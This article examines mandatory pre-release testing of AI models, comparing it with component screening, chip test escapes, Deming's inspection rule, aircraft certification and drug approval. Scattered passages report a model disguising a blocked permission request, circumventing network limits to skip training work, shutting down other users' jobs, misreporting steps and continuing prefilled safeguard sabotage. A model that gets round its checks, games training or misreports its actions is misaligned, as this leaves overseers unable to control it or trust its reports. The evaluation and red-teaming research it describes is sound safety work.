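# Mandatory testing of AI models before release, and how well tests find their defects

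## What is pre-release testing of an AI model, and what counts as a defect?

Pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment testing, is the testing of a finished or nearly finished artificial intelligence (AI) model before people outside the company that built it can use it. The developer's own staff do most of it, while outside specialists and government bodies, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do some. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that much of this work is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it mandatory. In 2026 the US government and Congress began to consider going further. One argument for compulsory testing comes from manufacturing, where factories test components before fitting them into products.

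A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training adjusts until the network produces useful text, code or images. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and user interface. The difference matters because either can go wrong without the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI company's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model misbehaved but the rest of the system stopped it. An early version of the model tried to start a process with higher permissions than it was meant to have. Claude Code, the company's programming product, blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the request and tried again, and Claude Code blocked that attempt too.

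### From training to release

Developers test a model during training by saving copies of it, called snapshots, and testing those. They may also keep a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The review found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

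Anthropic ran the next tests before its own staff could use the model widely. A developer's employees usually work with a model for weeks before the public does, and a model with access to internal computers can do damage there. Anthropic therefore held the first usable version back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from inside the company. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals of its own, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

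The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. When asked to stop one test job on a shared server, an early version shut down all users' similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. It said it had missed them in testing because long working sessions are hard to imitate, rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use.

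Before release, Anthropic tested the final snapshot and gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to run their own tests. These covered cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the general public. Instead, it offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

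Testing can continue after release, and updates are a reason to continue it. Further training changes a model, so a test result applies to the version tested. Nearly all of the serious incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. An update can also introduce a problem that an earlier version did not have. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the web page for its defensive security programme.

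### Capability evaluations, propensity evaluations and red teaming

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. In one, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Firefox 147, a version of the web browser with security flaws that its maker, Mozilla, has since fixed. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the browser's usual defences. The model had to turn a crash into a working attack that read a secret file and copied it elsewhere. It had five attempts from each category, 250 in all, and each attempt scored zero, a half for partial control or one for full control. Mythos Preview exploited the flaws reliably, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still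 outperformed the older models when the testers removed those two.

Such a test can show that a model has an ability. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing the ability out. Outside testers who set Mythos Preview to attack simulated computer networks found that it was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so they treated their results as a lower bound on its ability.

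Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it *tends* to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately trivial example in which the model must pick whichever of two pots, one red and one blue, holds more money. The sums are easy, so a wrong answer suggests a preference for a colour rather than poor arithmetic. Developers apply the same idea to more serious tendencies. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on that model, includes an honesty test that checks for answers that contradict what the model has learned.

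Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards include the refusals that a developer trains into the model, the filters that watch its inputs and outputs, and limits on who may use it. A safeguard may stop one kind of attack but not another. During the 24-hour check, security specialists tried to get Mythos Preview to copy out its own weights or steal the company's most important cryptographic keys, but it refused. Outside evaluators had more success when they wrote the opening of a transcript in which the model was already sabotaging its safeguards, then let it continue. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

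Testers often need different versions of the same model to test its safeguards and its capabilities. A refusal is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it can prevent testers from measuring what the model can do. Developers therefore often weaken or remove the safeguards on models they give CAISI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre.

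### Faults and failures

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a flaw inside a product, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that results when something triggers the fault. A fault can go unnoticed for years. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

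When a programmer finds a fault in ordinary software, they can rewrite the faulty line, but an AI model has no equivalent line to rewrite. Testers can often work out what triggers a failure. Anthropic found, for example, that Mythos Preview was most likely to work around restrictions when it lacked the access a task needed, or when a bug or an outage blocked it. Researchers can also look for patterns in the network's internal activity, and in some incidents they found signals associated with concealment. But Anthropic dealt with the behaviour mainly by training the model further, and then had to test it again to see whether the failures had become rarer.

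### Why "defect" is hard to define

A machined part is defective if any dimension falls outside the limits on its drawing, even if the part would have worked. Nobody has written such a document for a general-purpose AI model, which has to respond to requests that its makers never thought of. The nearest thing Anthropic has is a text it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company trains its models to follow this text and tests how well they do so. But the constitution describes character and values, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer complies. Anthropic says that the subtler parts of a model's character are hard to capture in formal tests.

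Even a tendency that testers can measure may have no fixed limit. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues express the difficulty in a formula for the probability that a model succeeds at a task:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a sets how sharply success falls at the ends of the range, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The first σ term is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. If u is infinite, the second term is 1 and the formula becomes the standard one for capabilities, in which more is always better.

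In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average value, $15. A very reckless model chooses the chance of $500, while a model only slightly too cautious takes the $10. The amount of bias a model can have without making a mistake also varies by task. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a very slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference does no harm. An engineering drawing can state one tolerance for every copy of a part, but the same bias in a model may be a defect in one job and irrelevant in another.

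In practice, tests before release look for three different things, and only some of them are defects in the ordinary sense.

A model can work as built and still have a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview's partners want it for its skill at finding security flaws, but the same skill would help an attacker. There is nothing to repair, so the developer has to decide who gets access and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

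A model has an unwanted tendency when it does things that its developer did not intend, such as shutting down other people's computing jobs or reporting steps that it never carried out. More training may reduce the tendency. How often a model misbehaves is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by almost every measure, but also thought it likely to pose the greatest risk from misbehaviour of any of its models. A more capable model can do more harm even if it rarely misbehaves, and people give it harder work with less supervision.

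A safeguard that can be bypassed is closest to a defect in a manufactured product, since the safeguard has a definite job and fails to do it. But whether a safeguard is adequate depends on who will use the model. Anthropic monitored its security partners for misuse but chose not to block their requests automatically, because defenders need to do things that resemble attacks. It planned to block prohibited uses of generally released models with strong cyber skills, so a missing block would be a defect in those models.

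### The events of 2026 and the manufacturing argument

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, the company and its partners had used it to find more than ten thousand, according to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Other companies' models seemed likely to gain the same ability soon, and no US federal law required those companies to withhold them as Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview.

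On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and study them afterwards. NIST said CAISI had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Mythos was only one cause of the government's interest. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. A source also told Axios that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for government use was in the works before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

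The day after the CAISI announcement, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a possible order under which new models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June sets up only voluntary government access to models and states that it authorises no compulsory licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

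Hassett's comparison was with medicines, but a simpler argument comes from manufacturing. Factories test components before assembly because a bad part does more damage, and costs more to deal with, once it is inside a product. Companies now build AI models into many products, so by this argument the law should require each model to be tested first. The legal requirement needs a separate justification, because factories usually test their parts out of self-interest, without being required to.

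*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, also draws an objection to testing from manufacturing. It cites the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who told Japanese executives in 1950 to stop relying on inspection for quality because inspection finds defects without preventing them. The post promotes its writer's own technical alternative, so its confidence that testing is outdated deserves some caution. Two of its observations are harder to dismiss. An engineer can see a cracked weld, but much of what happens inside a model is unreadable even to its developers. Users will also send the model requests, and use it in settings, that no tester tried. The manufacturing argument depends on whether a model resembles a component in the ways that make screening worthwhile, and on whether tests can find its defects at all.

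## How do factories screen components, and when does it pay?

Component screening means testing every part a factory makes or buys and removing the bad ones before assembly or sale. Engineers test a design on a few prototypes, but a sound design can still yield bad copies, because making an electronic product takes hundreds of operations and any of them can introduce a flaw.

### Early failures and burn-in

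Electronic parts are most likely to fail when they are new or old, so a graph of their failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub, as *Infant Mortality*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, explains. The rate falls over the first weeks or months as the weakest units fail, stays low and roughly flat for most of the product's life, and rises again as parts wear out. Engineers call the early failures infant mortality. Their usual cause is a flaw too subtle for an ordinary final test to catch, such as a thin spot in a transistor's insulation or a gap in a metal connection.

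*RADC Guide to Environmental Stress Screening* (Florentino, 1986), a handbook for the US Air Force, distinguishes latent defects from patent defects, which ordinary inspection can find. A missing part is a patent defect, while a poorly formed solder joint is a latent one because it conducts electricity well until heat or vibration breaks it. Testing whether the product works cannot find a latent defect while the product still works, so the factory has to make the weak part fail first.

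Burn-in does this with heat and voltage. The factory runs parts at or near their rated limits for a few hours, or for several hundred hours if they are going into aircraft or medical equipment, and discards those that fail. Heat speeds up many of the processes that turn a weak spot into a failure, and the Arrhenius equation gives the size of the effect:

acceleration = exp[(E/k)(1/A − 1/B)]

Here A is the normal operating temperature and B the oven temperature, both in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant. E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the failure process depends on temperature. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times faster at 125°C, so two days in the oven are equivalent to about five months of use. Different kinds of flaw have different values of E, and some respond more to voltage or humidity than to heat, so engineers need to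 know how a part fails before they can choose the right stress. They also have to limit burn-in, because it ages the good parts too. IEEE's *Burn In* warns that too much can make the surviving parts less reliable in the long run.

The US military began to require burn-in during the Minuteman missile programme, where it exposed defects in new types of part made in small numbers, according to *Product Screening and Burn-In Strategies*, a textbook chapter. By 1968 burn-in was part of a military standard for microchips. Missile and spacecraft builders had a particular reason to screen, since nobody can replace a part after launch. Florentino calculates that 5,000 chips of the strictest military grade, Class S, would average less than one failure in 50,000 hours of gentle use. Lower-grade chips of the same type, made with looser process controls and less screening, would have about 20 more failures.

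Environmental stress screening extends the idea from single parts to circuit boards and whole units, mainly by changing their temperature rapidly and shaking them. Temperature changes are better at exposing contamination and parts whose electrical properties drift, while vibration is better at exposing loose hardware and debris. A screen has to succeed twice, because the stress must turn the latent defect into a failure and a test must then detect that failure. If D is the average number of defects per unit at the start, s the share that the stress triggers and d the share of those that the test detects, the average number left is

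D × (1 − s × d)

With s at 80% and d at 90%, the screen removes 72% of the defects.

In practice engineers do not know D or s, so the results are hard to interpret. A low failure rate may mean that the batch is good or the screen is weak, and a high one may mean that the batch is bad or the screen is breaking sound units. Florentino proposes running the same test immediately before and after the stress, then recording which units fail later.

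### Testing every unit or only a sample

Factories can use acceptance sampling to avoid the cost of testing every unit. An inspector tests a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Suppose the inspector tests 50 units and accepts the batch only if all 50 work. A large batch with 5% defective units has an 8% chance of being accepted (0.95 to the power of 50), but a batch with 1% defective units has a 61% chance. If that batch is accepted, the factory uses nearly all of the defective units in it.

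Sampling works well when defects are concentrated in a few bad batches. Florentino cites data on microchips in which 75–80% of batches had no failures when the buyer tested them again, while 5% of batches accounted for 90–95% of all failures. Sampling works badly when defects are rare and scattered. An inspector would have to test about 30,000 units to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect in a supply with 100 defective units per million.

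Testing every unit also produces errors. One manufacturer tested about 76,000 incoming microchips and retested 525 of those it had rejected. About half passed the retest. Florentino lists tester error and handling damage among the possible explanations for such discrepancies. Some of the chips that passed may have been sound all along, and others may have had intermittent faults.

### How many defective chips pass their tests?

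A defective item that passes its tests is a test escape. In 1981 the engineers Williams and Brown published a formula for the share of shipped chips that are escapes:

DL = 1 − Y^(1−T)

DL is the defect level, the share of chips passing the test that are defective. Y is the yield, the share of manufactured chips that have no defects. T is the share of possible faults that the test covers.

Tahoori (2010) derives the formula in *Testing Digital Systems I*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose a chip has n places where a fault could occur, each with the same small probability q, and that faults occur independently. The chip is sound if all n places are sound, so the yield Y is (1 − q)^n. A test that checks m of the places passes the chip if those m are sound, which has probability (1 − q)^m. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of passing chips that are sound, (1 − q)^(n−m).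 Since T is m/n, this share equals Y^(1−T), and the remaining passing chips are the escapes.

If 90% of chips are sound and the test covers 99% of possible faults, DL is 1 − 0.9^0.01, or about 1,050 defective chips per million. The same test lets through far more when the factory's yield is lower:

| Share of faults covered (T) | Escapes per million, Y = 0.9 | Escapes per million, Y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
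| 90% | 10,500 | 67,000 |
| 99% | 1,050 | 6,900 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 690 |

Real factories depart from the formula in two ways, and the first works in their favour. Defects cluster, so a chip with one fault often has several, and a test that misses one may detect another. In an experiment on the Motorola 6802 processor that Tahoori describes, the formula predicted 14,454 escapes per million at 96.6% coverage, but the measured figure was 8,471. A version that allows for clustering, with an average of two faults per bad chip, predicted 6,869, which was closer but too low. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) concluded that manufacturers can meet a given quality target with less coverage than Williams and Brown's formula implies.

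More defective chips can escape testing than the formula predicts because of how T, the test coverage, is calculated. Nobody can list every physical flaw a chip might have, so engineers calculate coverage from a simplified model of faults. The most common model assumes that a signal is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. A test can cover every such fault and still miss a slow connection. UMBC's *Test Economics*, a university lecture, gives an example from IBM, which tested 18,466 chips with 99.79% coverage of stuck signals. A model in which defects cluster gave an estimate of 168 escapes per million, compared with about 570 from the original formula. But IBM ran the tests at 2.5 megahertz, and parts of the chip were designed for 40 or 50, so neither estimate includes chips that would fail only at full speed.

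### Chips that pass and then compute wrongly

Data centres provide a harsher check on these estimates because they run huge numbers of chips for years. Chip makers aim for about 100 defective parts per million in ordinary commercial products and close to none in chips for cars, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computing researchers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google found around 5,000 per million over the chips' lifetimes. The paper estimates that about 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine. It had not improved much over four generations, although makers were testing the newer chips more.

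Part of the reason is that a chip maker can rarely test a chip for more than a few minutes, while the tests that data centres rely on can last hours. Another reason is that manufacturers seldom learn why a defective chip passed their tests. Google sent fewer than 10% of its suspect chips back for analysis, choosing those that looked most informative, and the makers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of them. Another 29% now failed tests they had originally passed, which means that they had deteriorated after leaving the factory, even though it used burn-in.

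The faults are also hard to trigger. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 Google servers that the company already suspected or knew to be defective. Their method runs an instruction twice with the same inputs, within the same program, and compares the results. On a defective chip the results can differ, because the error depends on what the chip has just been doing and on its voltage and temperature. The method exposed 100 defective servers, and its checks found 39% more than checks on the final output of the same programs. Only one of the servers they analysed produced its error when the test was a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, and some needed a full program.

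Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI models, have the same problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, where engineers started ten training runs from the same saved point on the same machines. The first two went wrong, the next two ran normally, and several later ones went wrong at different moments. A defective GPU caused these failures. Across 23 such GPUs, repeating a job that had triggered an error produced one anywhere from every time to once in a hundred million repeats. The company found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

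A second ByteDance paper, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), puts the share of faulty GPUs that standard diagnostics detect higher, at about 70%. Both estimates depend on which faulty chips the company had found by other means, so neither is a firm measure of the true detection rate. Meta's engineers use a better test, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). They make the GPUs in a machine repeat the same work and look for the one whose result differs from the rest. During burn-in, this check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip vendor's own tool.

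Even a perfect test on delivery would miss some of these chips. On one common type of Google server, a few days of testing between installation and first use caught 12% of the machines that turned out to be defective. At ByteDance, burn-in before use caught 25% of the corrupting GPUs, and 40% showed their first error only after about a year. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual damage from heavy use. Mitra and colleagues doubt that ordinary ageing causes the failures at Google, which usually come well before the end of a chip's expected life. Both could be right, because the two companies' evidence covers different types of chip, though Google's covers far more chips. Either way, operators have to keep testing chips that have already passed.

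### When does inspection pay?

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who warned Japanese executives against relying on inspection, also worked out when a factory should inspect every incoming part. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the reasoning in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective and c the cost of inspecting one part. Let b be the cost of letting a defective part through, which includes taking the finished product apart, repairing it and testing it again. Finding a replacement for a defective part costs r.

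If the factory inspects every part, it pays c + pr per part on average. If it inspects none, it pays p(b + r). The replacement cost pr appears in both and cancels out, so inspection is cheaper when c is less than pb, or

p > c/b

When defects arrive at random and at a steady rate, inspecting any one part saves pb − c on average, where p is the chance that the part is defective, b is the money saved by catching a defect, and c is the cost of an inspection. If that amount is positive, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is negative, none, which Deming called the all-or-none rule. Inspecting half the parts would produce only half the gain or half the loss.

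In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television with a bad one. Testing would pay if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company wasted nearly $18 per television by testing all 60 circuits in each. In another example, a department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. Checking would pay if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes. The error rate was 0.1%, so it was cheaper to check every transaction.

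The rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product, that a bad part always makes that product fail, and that spare parts are available. It also assumes a stable defect rate, which is why Deming still wanted factories to inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process had not changed. Finally, it assumes perfect inspection. If inspection finds only a share d of the bad parts, it saves d × p × b, and the threshold defect rate rises to c/(d × b), so the threshold doubles when inspection finds half the bad parts.

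### Why Deming wanted less inspection

The third of Deming's 14 points for managers begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" (Institute for Manufacturing, *Deming's 14 points*). He wanted factories to build quality in from the start so that they would no longer need to inspect everything. This seems to contradict his own rule, which sometimes requires full inspection.

The rule and the advice are consistent because the rule applies to the current p, while the advice is about reducing it. Sorting the parts doesn't change p for the next batch, but finding and removing the cause of the defects lowers it. Once p is below c/b, inspection is no longer worth its cost. Screening can help lower p if engineers study the parts that fail. Florentino treats this as one of the two main benefits of screening, along with removing the bad parts.

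Factories do not always improve a process enough to stop inspecting. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, analysed several cases in which the rule called for inspecting everything and doing so had saved money. In several of them, the process went a long time without improving enough for inspection to stop. The manufacturing consultant Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that car makers still test every engine. Deming made an exception for extreme cases such as threats to safety, according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*. This fits his arithmetic, because when a bad part could kill someone, b is so large that even a tiny defect rate justifies inspection.

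### Does a defect cost ten times more at each stage?

Manufacturers often justify early screening with a rule of thumb that a defect costs ten times more to deal with at each later stage. Florentino makes a stronger claim, that the effort to test, trace and repair a fault grows at least tenfold at each level of assembly. Some increase is plausible, because a bad chip takes moments to replace before it is installed, but finding it inside a radar set means testing the set, then the unit, then the board. Large products are also more likely to contain a defect. If 100 parts per million are bad, only about 37% of systems with 10,000 parts will have no bad parts.

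There is less evidence for the number ten. Mitra and colleagues say that the cost of finding a defective machine rises significantly from tests before use to checks inside running software, but they give no fixed multiple. Deming's examples use a different ratio, the cost of a late repair to the cost of an inspection, which was 100 for the televisions and 2,000 for the store. A factory can measure its own costs, so it has little reason to rely on a general figure.

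Even a steep rise would not prove that screening pays, because screening can be expensive too. Florentino warns that simple equipment may contain so few latent defects that a full programme costs a great deal for each one it removes. Spending $10,000 to $15,000 per defect, in 1986 prices, might make sense for a critical military mission but would be hard to justify elsewhere.

Software engineers have long repeated a version of the same rule, but the evidence for it is weaker. Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that problems fixed in a later phase did not consistently take much more effort than problems fixed soon after they arose. Programmers can reach a fault without dismantling anything, and they can send a correction to every user at once. However, the study measured the effort of fixing problems, not the harm that a fault in released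 software can do to users before anyone fixes it.

### The conditions for successful screening

Screening every unit makes sense only if the units differ. Vavelidou and colleagues note that a manufacturing defect affects some chips and not others, each in its own way, whereas a design error affects most or all chips in a batch. If every unit has the same flaw, testing one thoroughly is as informative as testing a million. This applies to AI models because copies of the same model have identical weights.

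The factory also has to know what kinds of fault to expect. Burn-in works on weak insulation because engineers know that heat and voltage will break it. Where they know less, they depend partly on luck. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one broad class of chip defects, the fault models behind the tests cannot explain more than 90% of the detections. The tests found those chips by accident, and the number of defective chips they missed is unknown.

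A test will miss even a known fault if it cannot trigger it in the time available. Most of Google's defective servers failed only when running a particular sequence of instructions, and some also needed a particular voltage or temperature. There are far too many possible combinations for any factory to try them all.

Finally, screening pays only if bad units are cheap to discard. Google usually replaces a suspect chip without diagnosing it, because a diagnosis can take engineers months and a new chip costs less. False alarms are tolerable because each one wastes a single chip. A manufacturer that had spent its whole budget on one unit would have to find the fault and repair it.

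## Is an AI model like a component, a design or a finished product?

People who compare AI models with factory components may be thinking of each running copy of a model, the design behind those copies, or a part that other companies buy and build into their products. Screening suits parts that differ from one another, have known kinds of fault, fail when a test applies the right stress, and are cheap to throw away. How well a model fits that description depends on which of the three comparisons is meant.

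### Running copies as parts

A company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of it, all with the same weights. If the model tends to invent facts about medicines, every copy will too, so testing a second copy would reveal nothing that more testing of the first could not.

The same question can still produce different answers, because most services choose each word partly at random. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that even a fixed model may not repeat its output when given identical inputs. Testers therefore have to run the same test many times, but they can do every run on one copy of the model.

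Copies of a model differ in the hardware and software that run them. Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needs its own software. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults outside the weights that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

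A second fault, on the Google chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes caused completely wrong results in the step that finds the most likely next words. Engineers exposed this fault when they removed an older workaround that had been hiding it. It appeared or disappeared depending on what the chip had just been doing and whether debugging tools were on, much like the errors of the defective chips in Google's data centres.

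Screening makes more sense for faults like these, because they affect some copies and not others. Anthropic ran benchmarks and spot checks and tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the servers that handle real requests. All three faults came from changes to the serving software after the affected models were already in public use, so a compulsory test before release would have come too early to find them.

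### The model as a design

Since copies of an AI model are alike, it makes more sense to test the model than each copy. Regulators do something similar when they approve a type of aircraft or car. Under type approval, a manufacturer has to show that a design is acceptable, and can then sell copies without getting the design approved again for each one.

Alp's aviation case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, distinguishes between testing whether a design meets the regulator's standards and testing whether a finished aircraft matches its design. Aviation needs both because two aircraft built from the same drawings can differ. The second check is much easier for an AI model, since a computer can confirm in moments that two files of weights are identical. The software that runs the model still needs its own checks.

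An aircraft's type certificate covers its structure, engines, electronics and operating limits. Obtaining one typically takes five to ten years of engineering and testing and costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to AirlineFYI's *How Aircraft Are Certified*, a general guide. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* explains that the manufacturer has to prove that its test aircraft match the design, and that a failed test often leads to a repeat. Most of the records have to last as long as the certificate, because engineers may need them to approve a later change or investigate an accident. After a failed test, engineers correct the design and test again rather than discard it, as AI developers do with a model.

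Governments can regulate cars with or without approving them before sale. In the European Union, a national authority approves each type of car after testing representative vehicles, then checks that the factory keeps building cars that match the approved type. If the manufacturer changes the design beyond the approved description, it has to apply for an extension of the approval. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of the cars after they go on sale.

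Changes are a harder problem for AI, because developers revise their models far more often than Boeing or Airbus revises an aircraft. Zietsman describes an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. The standard requires the company to prove in every case that an earlier approval still holds. If nothing has changed, the approval stands. If only the setting has changed, the company has to show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself has changed, the company has to work out which parts of the approval the change affects and obtain those parts again.

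AI developers would struggle with the analysis that the third situation requires. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, makes this analysis possible by requiring written records. For the most critical software, engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and link every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts against the manufacturer even if it works. A trained network has no pieces that engineers could link to requirements, and further training can change any of its behaviour. Zietsman, who promotes a scheme for auditing the written instructions that companies give AI systems, quotes a European aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation in such systems "statistical rather than deterministic". This difficulty exists whether or not the auditing scheme works. *On the Applicability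 of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of ways to certify machine learning for safety-critical uses, which found no single method sufficient at every level of risk.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from aviation, where regulators set measurable safety thresholds even for very complex systems. It argues that AI regulation lacks such thresholds. But aviation regulators could set theirs because engineers largely agree on what an aircraft has to do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard or the outcome of a clinical trial. It also warns that AI abilities change so quickly that what an audit before release has to assess keeps changing.

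### Medicines and the "FDA drug" comparison

Medicines, unlike aircraft, resemble AI models in that chemists cannot work out all of a drug's effects from its formula, just as developers cannot work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. Regulators of medicines therefore have to rely heavily on experiments.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes the American drug approval process in a Microsoft podcast (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, *AI Testing and Evaluation*). In the first phase, companies usually give the drug to healthy people to see whether it is toxic. In the second, they give it to patients, often comparing them with others who do not receive it, and look mainly at safety. The third phase is a large randomised trial of whether the drug works. The companies run the trials, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specifies much of what they must do and can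 keep the drug off the market. In a case study for Microsoft, Benamouzig and Carpenter call this "approval regulation", which combines a required minimum of experiments with a possible government veto.

The Futurium post that applies Deming's ideas to AI estimates that an airliner takes about a decade to go from a settled design to commercial service and a new medicine takes longer, while an AI model can go from a training run to hundreds of millions of users in months or even weeks. These figures are rough, but the gap would be wide even if they were far off.

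The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease, at a particular dose, taken in a particular way. A company that wants approval for another disease has to provide more evidence. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of uses. The FDA does assess AI products that have a defined medical purpose, and according to Sullivan and colleagues it has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices with AI. It also has a way to handle updates. Zietsman explains that a manufacturer can set out in a plan which changes it expects to make to an algorithm and what level of performance would require it to apply again.

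Drug regulators sometimes accept a stand-in measure, such as tumour size instead of patient survival. In the same podcast, Chad Atalla, a scientist at Microsoft, says that AI testers rely on such stand-ins almost by default. They observe how a model behaves in a test and assume that the behaviour would lead to a certain kind of harm. Few follow the model's users to see whether the harm occurs. Atalla would like long studies that follow users, similar to phase 3 drug trials, but does not think developers could complete one before releasing each model.

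In May 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett compared AI testing with drug approval. The stated aim was to give developers "a clear road map" for models that might create security vulnerabilities. Hassett called Mythos the first such model, according to Fortune (2026).

The order that followed has little in common with drug approval. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order might weaken America's lead over China, and the version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Because taking part is voluntary, the order has neither of the two elements in Benamouzig and Carpenter's definition.

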